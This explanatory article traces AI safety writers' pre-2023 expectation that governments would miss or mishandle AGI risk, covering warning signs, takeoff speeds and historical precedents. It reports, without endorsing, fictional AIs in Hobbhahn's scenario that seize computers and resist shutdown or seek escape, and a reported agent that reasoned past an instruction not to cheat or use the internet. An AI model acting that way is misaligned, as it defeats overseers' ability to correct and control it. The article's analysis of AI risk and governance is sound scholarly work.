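# The pre-2023 expectation that governments would ignore AGI risk until too late

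## What did people expect governments to do about AGI, and who expected it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Since the early 2000s, some researchers and writers have argued that such systems, or the far more capable ones that might follow, could kill very many people or permanently take control from humanity. This danger is called catastrophic AI risk. The usual argument is roughly that developers may not know how to give an AI system goals that are good for people, and that people may be unable to stop or correct a system much more capable than its makers once it pursues the wrong goals.

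The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, funders and writers who worked on AGI risk before it drew wide attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, and later started LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where much of the early debate took place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risk to a general audience. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, paid for much of the work. Many members also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and they debated strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum.

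Before 2023 many of these people did not expect much help from governments. They thought officials would notice the danger too late, or do nothing about it, or do too little. These are three separate claims, and people who held one did not always hold the others:

- No warning: the danger arrives unseen, so there is nothing for a government to react to.
- No response: the warnings come, and leaders do not act on them.
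- Insufficient response: leaders act, but not well enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The difference matters when checking the expectation against events. A new AI safety law is evidence against "no response", but it is almost no evidence for or against "insufficient response". All three claims are also about what governments would do if left to themselves, so a person could believe all of them and still spend a career trying to keep them from coming true.

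### The argument for hope and the three doubts

The three claims appear together in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), a short post by Luke Muehlhauser, who was then MIRI's executive director and later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance (the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI). Muehlhauser asked whether the world could trust its top decision-makers to handle human-level AI without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. His "elites" included corporate leaders, so the post is only partly about governments.

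He began with reasons for concern. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had believed AI was just around the corner had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly. AI might also arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

Then he set out the case on the other side, whose structure he credited to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument himself, and he cautioned that Shulman did not necessarily endorse its details. It has four steps:

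1. If visible signals come before AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals probably will come before AI.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine.

As evidence for step 1, the post cites governments' effective measures against asteroids and the large resources they were devoting to climate change. Selfishness might also motivate leaders to reduce AI risk, presumably because a leader who loses control of an AI system is among its victims, whereas the harms of climate change fall largely on other people.

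Step 2 is based on how AI had developed up to then. New ideas often need years of tweaking before they work, and performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly improved along smooth curves. Announcements that a machine had matched humans at some task should become more frequent as AGI drew near, and researchers could chart a system's ability to improve itself.

The support for step 4 is more mixed. Leaders could find the best experts by crude markers such as Nobel prizes. The easiest AI designs to build might have a tendency to act that is easy to adjust. Early AI systems could help solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races might be possible to overcome.

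Muehlhauser noted that the argument is not deductively valid, partly because steps 1 and 2 claim only that something is probable. Step 4 has no such hedge, but he doubted it too. The chance of a good outcome through safety measures is P(signals) × P(measures, given signals) × P(fine, given both). He put the chance of no visible signals at more than 10 percent, so the first factor is below 0.9. He gave no figures for the other two, but as an illustration, the product would be about 0.73 if both were 0.9 and about 0.44 if both were 0.7. The total chance of a good outcome could be higher, because things could also go well with no safety measures if AI turned out to be easy to make safe. Someone who expects AI to be easy to make safe has little reason to care how governments behave.

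His three doubts challenge the three factors. He thought that elites often fail to take effective action despite plenty of warning, which corresponds to "no response", although ineffective action would also count as "insufficient response". He put the chance of no visible signals above 10 percent, which corresponds to "no warning". He also thought the safety measures that elites did take would likely be insufficient.

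He was not equally confident of all three. "More than 10 percent" is compatible with signals being much the likelier case, and he used "likely" only for the claim that measures would fall short. He seems to have leaned towards a world where leaders see the danger and act, but do not do enough. That forecast is much milder than one in which governments ignore the danger until the end, and it is harder to refute.

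He also treated the question as open. He asked readers which historical events resembled AI risk, which led to case studies at MIRI. For some time afterwards, he listened to audiobooks on nuclear weapons, intelligence agencies, finance and other subjects, and posted passages relevant to how well policymakers would deal with AGI. He said he was only collecting the passages and had left out the analysis.

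### Who held the expectation, and how firmly

Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than Muehlhauser, for a different reason. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of an October 2013 meeting between the two of them and three sceptics of MIRI's plans: Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy; the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt; and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky opened by saying that civilization did not seem to be handling "AI friendliness" (making AI that is good for people) on its own, that he did not particularly expect this to change, and that MIRI should therefore just do the work.

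Later in the meeting he said he would be "much more optimistic of our civilization handling it well" if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually growing size, which people could plot on neat charts. He expected no such series, because he thought the serious problems would begin only once an AI had started improving itself very fast. His pessimism about society therefore depended largely on there being no warning, a claim he defended again in his 2017 essay on why there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares still defend a version of it in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would give no warning shots, though weaker systems might well cause disasters first.

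Steinhardt disagreed in the same meeting. He thought people had strong incentives to solve one central problem, specifying how an AI should work out what to value, well before AI surpassed humans. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky replied that he believed this would still be true in 30 years. Yudkowsky spoke of "civilization", and the two were discussing a research problem, not governments in particular, so the exchange is evidence of general pessimism about society's competence and only indirectly a forecast about governments.

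In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) argued from the aftermath of COVID-19 that governments would probably not respond sanely even to a warning shot, meaning a visible AI accident or demonstration short of catastrophe. He wrote that the evidence had moved "a variety of people" towards his position but had not moved a variety of others. Some of those others told him they kept some hope because the government action that AI requires might be neither large nor precise. Others were hopeful because they thought good policy depended on how senior the sensible advisers were, and effective altruists in government were still young.

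The replies to Soares also show a divided community. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, suggested keeping perhaps a 10 percent hope that governments would behave sanely about AGI, since governments can be good at one hard thing and bad at an easier one. Another commenter thought Soares sounded like someone who had never studied political science, and listed threats that governments had acted on, such as the Y2K computer bug and asteroids. A third, in Britain, had come out of the pandemic with the impression that influencing policy was easy and neglected. One of Soares's defenders said Soares thought AGI was so much harder than anything governments had ever managed that even their best past performance would not be enough. This is an extreme form of the "insufficient response" view, and it could still be true even if governments did a good deal about AGI.

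Most people in the network never argued for the expectation, but it appears in the background of their stories about the future. The best-known example is *The next decades might be wild* (Hobbhahn, 2022), a scenario that describes AI development decade by decade to 2050 and beyond. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, posted it in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

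In his account of the 2020s, officials are overwhelmed and understaffed, and spend their time on scams, security breaches and liability disputes. They pass no foundational law. Long-term risks rarely reach the agenda because voters have more pressing worries. AI safety enters public debate and becomes a culture-war topic, and every half-decent bill picks up unrelated additions as it moves through the legislature.

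Accidents follow in the 2030s. Hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it, somebody uses it to design a pathogen, and the release of that pathogen at Dubai's airport kills about 1,000 people. No major legislation follows, and the world forgets the release within a week. A personal assistant model tries to start a cult that will free it. A medical AI seizes computers and resists shutdown until people destroy the building. Incidents that cause billions of dollars in damage stay in the news for a few days, and the public forgets the steady run of strange incidents as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s".

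In Hobbhahn's scenario, there are plenty of warnings, and the public demands regulation much as it did after the 2008 crash. Governments respond with laws that achieve basically nothing except better poll ratings, though some rules do increase oversight by the 2040s. Hobbhahn mostly imagined "no response" after particular disasters and "insufficient response" over the long run, and he said his confidence in the exact scenario was low.

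The philosopher Stefan Schubert disputed several parts of the scenario. He thought a deadly AI incident would alarm people far more than an oil spill. Oil spills are familiar accidents, and people don't infer from one that worse ones are coming. Harm from a new, poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would give them reason to expect worse. Schubert also thought Hobbhahn overrated economic incentives and underrated the strength of governments, and he was not persuaded that their response would be so badly misdirected. He pointed out that how much people worry is fairly independent of how well the state can act on that worry. Hobbhahn had been pessimistic about both.

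Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, gave the name "sleepwalk bias" to the tendency to underestimate how hard people work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He left open whether people who study existential risk share it. He would not have been surprised if they did, but thought their long work on these questions might have led them to overcome the bias or even overcorrect for it. He also observed that people slide between predicting a disaster and warning of one. That makes scenarios hard to use as evidence of belief, because an author who wants readers to act has reason to describe a world in which nobody does.

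Several readers who commented on *The next decades might be wild* on the Effective Altruism Forum found it plausible. They argued about fossil fuels, unemployment and the quality of AI-written code, but nobody challenged its portrayal of governments as feeble. One comment thread proves little, but we would expect this silence if the assumption was so familiar that readers passed over it.

The usual label for this expectation comes from a critic. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, called it "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the premise that society would keep ignoring AI risk unless the safety community intervened. He argued that the events of that year had refuted it. He said the assumption was mostly implicit and only sometimes explicit, and his main examples were Hobbhahn's scenario and Yudkowsky's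 writing and debates. These are good examples of the belief, but examples from two authors don't establish how common it was, and a critic tends to pick the starkest passages.

### How common was it?

No poll from before 2023 appears to have asked members of the AI safety community whether they expected governments to act. The closest is *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which the think tank Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and described publicly in March 2023. Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. It asked for each person's "theory of victory" (the main plan by which humanity might get through the arrival of very powerful AI), their views on funding 53 intermediate goals, further goals worth pursuing, the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI,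 and the likely date of transformative AI. None of these questions covered how likely governments were to notice the problem or act on it.

The survey is indirect evidence that many people in the field did not regard policy as hopeless. A think tank could plausibly call at least a couple of hundred people knowledgeable about governing advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy commissioned the project to help it decide what to fund. People in the field could still have expected governments to do badly without their help.

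A commenter on Soares's post cited a prediction market that gave a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That market did not measure what people expected governments to do.

The remaining evidence is posts, comment threads and recollections. The recollections are biased because people wrote most of them in or after 2023, when the expectation already looked wrong, and often to criticise it. A commenter on Barnett's post who writes as JWS remembered a "vibe" in early safety work, particularly around MIRI and the San Francisco Bay Area, that the technology would arrive with enormous consequences and no social or political reaction at all. JWS also said that two of Open Philanthropy's models, which use trends in computing power to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, had no political levers. The observation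 is useful, but a model's builder may expect a large political reaction and still leave it out because politics is hard to model.

JWS suggested four causes. The Bay Area scene was full of techno-optimistic libertarians who assumed government would be useless. People had learned from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" to stay away from politics. Those who believed in a very fast takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI) thought governments would be irrelevant because they would have no time to act. And people saw AI risk as a purely technical problem.

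These are one person's guesses, and JWS conceded that the remark about libertarians was an overly broad stereotype. Barnett replied that he broadly shared that background but had expected regulation anyway, because governments generally regulate scary new technologies. He doubted that they would regulate well. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, questioned the influence of the essay, which calls politics an important place to apply reasoning but a terrible place to learn it. JWS answered that some readers had stretched it into a norm of ignoring politics altogether, and admitted to relying on "social experience and intuition". The suggestion about takeoff is the best supported, because Yudkowsky told Karnofsky's group in 2013 that he would be more hopeful about civilization if he expected disasters to build up gradually.

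Sammy Martin, who said he had written in 2020 about people underrating strong responses to crises, offered a different explanation in the same thread. By 2021, he argued, it was obvious to people inside the community that AI would transform the world within a few decades, and governments were doing nothing, so insiders naturally concluded that governments were incapable. Martin thought this was the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by character when circumstances explain it better. In his view, officials had not yet understood evidence that seemed plain to insiders, and would act once they did, though not necessarily well.

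## Would governments get a warning in time?

Martin's explanation assumes that officials would eventually see evidence they could understand. People who held the "no warning" claim doubted this, because they expected AI to look harmless, or at least unremarkable, until shortly before it became unstoppable. In that case, even an alert and competent government would have no evidence to act on.

### The brain in a box in a basement

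Yudkowsky described the best-known version of this picture in June 2011, in a live debate with the economist Robin Hanson, his former co-blogger. The topic was the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky argued that whoever set one off first would quickly control a far larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had controlled of theirs. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reported that the audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

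*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* records Yudkowsky's side of the argument. He tended to imagine what somebody else had called a "brain in a box in a basement". A small team, much like the would-be AGI projects of the time, has a few deep insights, combines them with published science, and works in its basement for a while until it builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows. Elsewhere he gave the timescale as weeks or hours, not years or decades.

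He had two main reasons for expecting such a sudden jump. One was the difference between chimpanzees and people. The two species have almost the same brain areas and split only about five million years ago, which he thought was too short a time for evolution to build much new machinery. Yet chimpanzees do no science and take almost no part in the economy. He expected one AI project to cross a similar threshold while everyone else was still below it. His other reason was speed. A laptop runs at about two billion cycles a second and a brain at about 200 cycles a second, so a machine that could think like a person but a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

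In this story a regulator never sees a product, a large staff or a big purchase of computers, because the team is small and has nothing to sell until it is too late. Yudkowsky thought the problem needed very good researchers with the freedom to explore, and perhaps ten more major insights, rather than extra workers or hardware. For the same reason he was "not very afraid" of government AI projects, whose officials wanted progress reports within two years and had so far produced nothing. He also said that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, planned to keep its most important insights private.

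Hanson thought, as Yudkowsky summarised it, that intelligence consists of many small pieces that many groups develop in different places, so nobody gets far ahead. If that were right, an entire industry would grow up in public before any single system became dangerous. Yudkowsky instead expected one small project to build such a system before the rest of the world knew how close it was. The basement was partly a figure of speech, and he said at a 2013 meeting transcribed by Open Philanthropy that the decisive project did not have to be in MIRI's own basement.

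### Smoke without a fire alarm

By 2017 AI was a fast-growing industry, and a program called AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at the board game Go. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that there would be many signs of AGI approaching, but none that would settle whether it was near.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, and those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to look calm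 while checking how the others react, and everyone sees a room full of calm people.

A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows it, so people can leave without embarrassment. The alarm isn't good evidence of a fire, though. Yudkowsky couldn't remember an alarm that had turned out to be for a real fire, and he thought smoke from under a door was stronger evidence.

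He was writing against the idea that work on AI safety could wait until AGI was closer. That plan needs some future event to tell everyone that it is time to start. According to Yudkowsky, leading researchers had already published the conditions under which they would believe that AGI was imminent:

- They can personally see how to build it with current tools.
- Their own work no longer feels difficult.
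- Their AI impresses them with how clever it is in ways that still seem magical, for example in conversation.

Yudkowsky thought all three conditions would be met too late. Researchers at the leading project would see how to build AGI before anyone else did, so everyone else could be close to it and still not know how. In 1939, for example, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The second condition would come too late because companies pay researchers to do things that are barely possible, so the job feels hard however good the tools get. On the third, he thought that an AI clever enough to satisfy these researchers would already be AGI.

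Any earlier sign would be open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo more significant because its methods were more general, but anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easy too. He also described a conference at which famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said AI could not score 80 or 90 percent on a language test where the best result was then 50 to 60 percent. Within months, somebody had reached about 70 percent.

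Yudkowsky still put "a significant chunk" of probability on the older view that there would be little visible sign until the equivalent of Hiroshima.

Some readers disagreed. One, who thought AGI was further away than Yudkowsky did, accepted that a secret project might be ahead of published research. But he or she found the argument not probabilistic enough, because seeing no evidence of such a project is weak evidence that there isn't one. Another pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. This suggests that governments could decide in advance which developments would trigger which actions, and rehearse those actions. Even an arbitrary threshold can work if people have agreed on it beforehand.

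### The case for a visible approach

Muehlhauser's 2013 argument for hope relied partly on AI progressing smoothly. *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* also suggests that if AI succeeds, it will probably be for reasons that researchers at the time can understand, so someone could explain the danger to officials. Muehlhauser still thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that there would be no visible signals.

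In a later post, *Will AGI surprise the world?*, Muehlhauser developed his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had predicted that each new breakthrough would look to the public like another press release about a computer winning a game, so the same few people would go on worrying. Muehlhauser expected officials and research funders to start responding once prestigious scientists said publicly that AGI was plausibly two to six decades away, as they had responded to ozone-destroying chemicals in the late 1970s and global warming in the late 1980s. He thought leaders would generally know that AGI was coming but would fail to fund and coordinate the necessary work.

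He still saw a "non-negligible" chance that AGI would arrive without warning, because mathematicians sometimes prove a theorem suddenly after decades of failure, and a single idea can make a calculation enormously faster. A commenter replied that such surprises come from problems small enough for one person to solve, and that when a result matters economically, people have usually been working on it for some time and already use cruder versions.

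Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this the centre of a 2018 post about takeoff speeds. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how he inherited the gradualist side from Hanson, who had expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. Hanson's version lost relevance as machine learning progressed faster than brain uploading. Christiano's basic argument was that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of AGI would have almost as big an impact. Somebody would therefore build the worse version first, and it would change the world before the better one arrived. He thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

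Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent in recent decades. Governments in that world would see several years of unprecedented growth before the fastest phase began. Christiano expected AI to transform the world sooner than people who predicted a fast takeoff did, because he thought weaker systems would already be doing much of the work.

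He answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution had not been trying to produce animals that were good at technology. A chimpanzee's uselessness at science is therefore weak evidence of how useful an almost-human AI would be, since developers will try to make every version useful. This reply seems to weaken the analogy a great deal, although it doesn't rule out a threshold that developers fail to anticipate.

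In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied to Christiano, and they discussed the possibility that weaker AI might impress people without transforming society until it crossed some threshold. Officials would then see remarkable demonstrations but an almost unchanged economy, and could reasonably conclude that there was no hurry.

Even a gradual approach to AGI might not feel like a warning. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* contrasts gradual progress with particle colliders and the first nuclear test, where there was a clear moment to stop and check for disaster. When capabilities increase slowly, researchers may take each small step without evaluating the risk carefully. But a slow takeoff also lets people experiment with earlier systems before any can cause a catastrophe. This opportunity seems more important for governments, because regulators can examine existing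 systems but can do little about ones nobody has built.

### What language models settled

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. OpenAI described GPT-2 publicly in 2019 and sold access to GPT-3 from 2020, more than two years before it released ChatGPT. Some of the world's largest companies then competed to sell similar products. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagined the warnings a policymaker was hearing in 2025, including one that spending on AI development was around $100 billion a year.

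Almost nothing in the literal basement story fits what happened. The leading projects need huge computers, and they sell weaker systems to pay for stronger ones. Anyone could watch the technology improve. Christiano's general expectation did much better, but nobody can yet check whether takeoff is slow by his definition, because the world economy has not yet doubled in four years. Muehlhauser's estimate is also consistent with what happened, since he thought visible signals were more likely, and one outcome is not enough to tell whether the chance of no signals was 10 percent or 30 percent.

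Steven Byrnes still defends the basement idea, though he wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that most safety researchers now regard it as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He thinks language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of AI, closer to how the human brain learns. He guesses that training it could take about one gaming graphics card, and that getting from a version that looks irrelevant to a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

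If Byrnes is right, everything governments have learned about language models would be of limited use, and tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the new kind of AI. He thinks that knowing where the giant data centres are would help only a little, and that governments have almost no chance of regulating people who experiment with small models and publish the results.

All of this depends on language models being a dead end, which Byrnes stated as a belief and did not argue for in the post. Language models might also help find his missing idea, and the people who found it first would then probably work at a large, well-known company. Byrnes anticipated something like this, but he doubted that language models would make the discovery and was not sure it would matter if they did. In a later discussion, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he still expected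 the next kind of AI to be qualitatively different. We don't consider his scenario refuted, but it is now a claim about a technology that nobody has shown to exist.

### Does everyone agree that it is time to act?

Yudkowsky's fire alarm claim was about whether people would agree that AGI was near, so the visibility of language models does not refute it. Some of its details did turn out wrong. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* treated an AI that seems clever in conversation as more or less the same thing as AGI. ChatGPT impressed millions of people in conversation, but most researchers did not think it was AGI. It arrived early enough to be a useful warning, before the burst of government activity in 2023. Yudkowsky also expected the heads of major AI groups to keep ridiculing fears of extinction until the end, but several of them signed a public statement about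 that risk in 2023.

The central prediction has held up better. He imagined sceptics late in AI's development saying that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about what this means. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* presents AGI largely as a term that companies revived for marketing. Clark's imaginary policymaker hears from a worried young person with a PhD that something like a god will arrive within two years, and has no obvious way to tell whether to believe it.

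The disagreement continued in 2026 with *Warning Shots*, a post describing capabilities that jump from month to month in ways specialists can see but most people cannot. It compares the public to spectators at a racetrack, who see only a flash whether a car is going 150 miles an hour or 400. More frequent progress can therefore make each advance less noticeable.

Another 2026 post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, is by someone at an AI safety organisation who had read about the risk for years without quite believing it, until an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. By the writer's account, one agent reasoned its way past an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet. The writer called this a warning shot and thought society was still "mostly not waking up", but found the American senator Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence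 encouraging. Someone replied that a report by the testing organisation METR had made the risk feel real to them.

This is what we would expect when there are signs of danger but no alarm, because people become convinced one at a time, by different events. Both posts come from people already close to the subject, so they are weak evidence about what officials privately believe. The writer also said that the world might never have learned of the incident if Hugging Face had not gone public. If that is right, governments can watch AI improve in general and still miss a particular danger, because they depend on companies to report what happens inside their systems.

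Yudkowsky was looking for an unmistakable sign "that everyone knows and agrees on", but governments rarely have one when they make laws. They need only enough evidence to persuade the people in charge. Officials began to act on AI in 2023, while experts were still arguing about how close AGI was.

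## Would governments act if they were warned?

Laws can pass while experts disagree, but officials must still decide that a disputed danger deserves their time and money. People who held the "no response" claim expected officials not to. Before 2023 governments had done too little about AGI for anyone to judge them on it directly, so both sides argued from how governments had handled other dangers. The arguments at first relied on a handful of historical cases, and from 2020 mostly on COVID-19.

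### MIRI's search for precedents

In 2013 Muehlhauser followed up his doubts about the world's elites by asking the researcher Jonah Sinick to study how policymakers had handled events resembling the arrival of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* gives the first results. Sinick had looked at only a few cases, some very briefly, and Muehlhauser published early to find out whether readers thought the project was worth continuing. He warned that it was too early to draw confident conclusions.

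The two of them listed six features of AGI that a past case should largely share to be informative. The table compares those features with the 2008 financial crisis, the case they described in the most detail.

| Feature of AGI | The 2008 financial crisis |
|---|---|
| It may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time | Similar: crises surprise people, though they happen with some regularity |
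| The world may have very little experience of it | Weak match: the crisis was new in its scale, but not in kind |
| A good outcome may require solving a hard global coordination problem | Fairly close: the problem was mostly American, but responsibility lay with many different groups |
| Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance | Unknown: Sinick had not gone deep enough to tell |
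| Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Partial: almost nobody's life was at stake and some key figures earned large bonuses, but officials had reputations to protect |
| Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit everyone | Much smaller than AGI, but closer in scale than the other risks in the study |

Sinick concluded that the decisions behind the 2008 financial crisis were "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will deal with AI risk successfully. The crash hurt a broad range of people, including many who held power, and they still failed to see the problem, coordinate and prevent it. He also thought the reasons for the failure could apply to AI. Lawrence Summers and other senior officials ignored warnings from Brooksley Born, a financial regulator, about excessive borrowing, which suggested that powerful people are prone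 to overconfidence and neglect unlikely disasters. No agency was responsible for some of the risks, so each official could assume that somebody else would handle them. Sinick thought people who considered AI risk large would act even if nobody else did, because otherwise they would die, but people who considered it small might well leave it to others.

The evidence for this is thin. Sinick relied on one book, *After the Music Stopped* by the economist Alan Blinder, and he already knew the outcome. He would have been much less likely to notice a crisis that regulators had quietly prevented. The case is also evidence only about whether leaders act before a disaster. Once large banks began to fail, governments spent enormous sums rescuing them, which is closer to the reaction people hoped an AI warning shot would produce.

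The other cases resembled AGI less, or Sinick had studied them less. MIRI judged that climate change gave limited insight because it gave leaders a weaker personal incentive to act and seemed likely to do very little damage compared with AGI. Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, were too small a risk to be a close comparison. Even the highest estimate Sinick found, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion.

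Global coordination eradicated smallpox, which was still killing about two million people a year in 1966. But the disease had been around for millennia, and a number of countries had already eliminated it at home. Eradicating it everywhere also saved those countries money, because they could stop vaccinating their own people. The United States spent about $100 million on routine smallpox vaccination in 1968.

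Sinick looked only briefly at two other cases, which point in different directions. Governments may have acted surprisingly quickly against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, although people dispute whether they acted quickly enough. In the Cuban missile crisis, leaders who had every personal reason to avoid nuclear war made many poor decisions. Sinick guessed that even a 1 percent chance of all-out war would make their conduct evidence against elites handling AI well. This is still the most worrying of his cases because the leaders' mistakes can't be blamed on a lack of incentive, though they did step back in the end.

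When MIRI posted the study on LessWrong, one reader saw a similarity to the 2008 financial crisis that Sinick had missed. Bankers did not want the boom to end because they were making money from it, and their technical methods drew in people who might have worked on reducing the risk. The reader argued that near-AGI systems would be very profitable too. Another reader thought nuclear weapons were by far the best comparison, because they came from new science, could be developed in secret and gave a large advantage to whoever got them first. A third asked why the study had left out the world wars, since John Maynard Keynes and other establishment figures had predicted the second decades ahead and nobody had averted it.

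### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert drew a more hopeful lesson from history. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* begins with Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Schubert grouped this with forecasts of environmental disaster, resource shortages and chaos from the Y2K computer bug. In most or all of these cases, he thought, a catastrophe could have happened if people hadn't worked hard to prevent it, and the forecasters hadn't accounted for that work.

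He suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. The other is that forecasts also serve as warnings, which encourages forecasters to be gloomy. A flat prediction of disaster is more frightening than "There will be a disaster if nobody acts", because everyone knows that somebody will act. The flat prediction may therefore prompt the effort that proves it wrong. If governments later act on AGI, people who said they wouldn't may deserve some of the credit.

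A reader replied with examples of disasters that people had failed to avert. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, but diplomats failed to resolve it. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain, although many German generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. The Titanic took more than two and a half hours to sink, but the crew failed to fill the lifeboats. Before 2008, traders took reckless risks because they assumed that central banks had learned to prevent recessions.

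Schubert answered that he had never claimed sleepwalking doesn't happen, only that people expect it more often than it occurs. He wasn't sure whether the examples were meant to show leaders failing to act or observers wrongly expecting them to act, and only the second would count against him. The traders of 2008 seem to be an example of the second, since they trusted the authorities and were let down.

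He later added a list of conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
2. It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who matter can't easily observe it. He gave the financial crisis as an example and "possibly AGI" as another.
3. People can see the danger, but it isn't vivid enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns. Climate change was his example.
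4. Conflicts between the parties, or the temptation to let others bear the cost, are hard to overcome.
5. The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

Yudkowsky believed that most of these would apply to AGI. Someone could therefore accept that sleepwalk bias exists, agree with Schubert about Marx and Y2K, and still expect governments to fail at this task. Schubert guessed that people don't distinguish enough between the two kinds of case, and that they sometimes underestimate sleepwalking too.

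For that reason, Schubert offered the bias as a "pro tanto" consideration, one that counts for something but that others can outweigh. The cartoonist Scott Adams had gone further, proposing a law that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert declined to endorse it. He thought people might even be too optimistic about existential risk on balance, and he warned that optimistic predictions can also defeat themselves by persuading people to relax.

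Another reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, with a record of how each turned out. Nobody in the discussion had such a sample, and the reader could think of examples on both sides.

### Two readings of the pandemic

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used COVID-19 to test the idea that a slow AI takeoff would give society time to learn. Her 2020 post, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, lists three supposed advantages of a slow takeoff: people can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in good time that there is a problem. She argued that the pandemic offered all three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

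- Experience: countries had dealt with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but the lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Advanced AI may differ from earlier AI in similar ways.
- Warning signs: experts had warned for years about a coronavirus outbreak, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China. Most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity, although both were cheap.
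- Agreement: people were still comparing the virus to flu in March 2020. Acting in time meant acting before there was a consensus and risking the appearance of panic.

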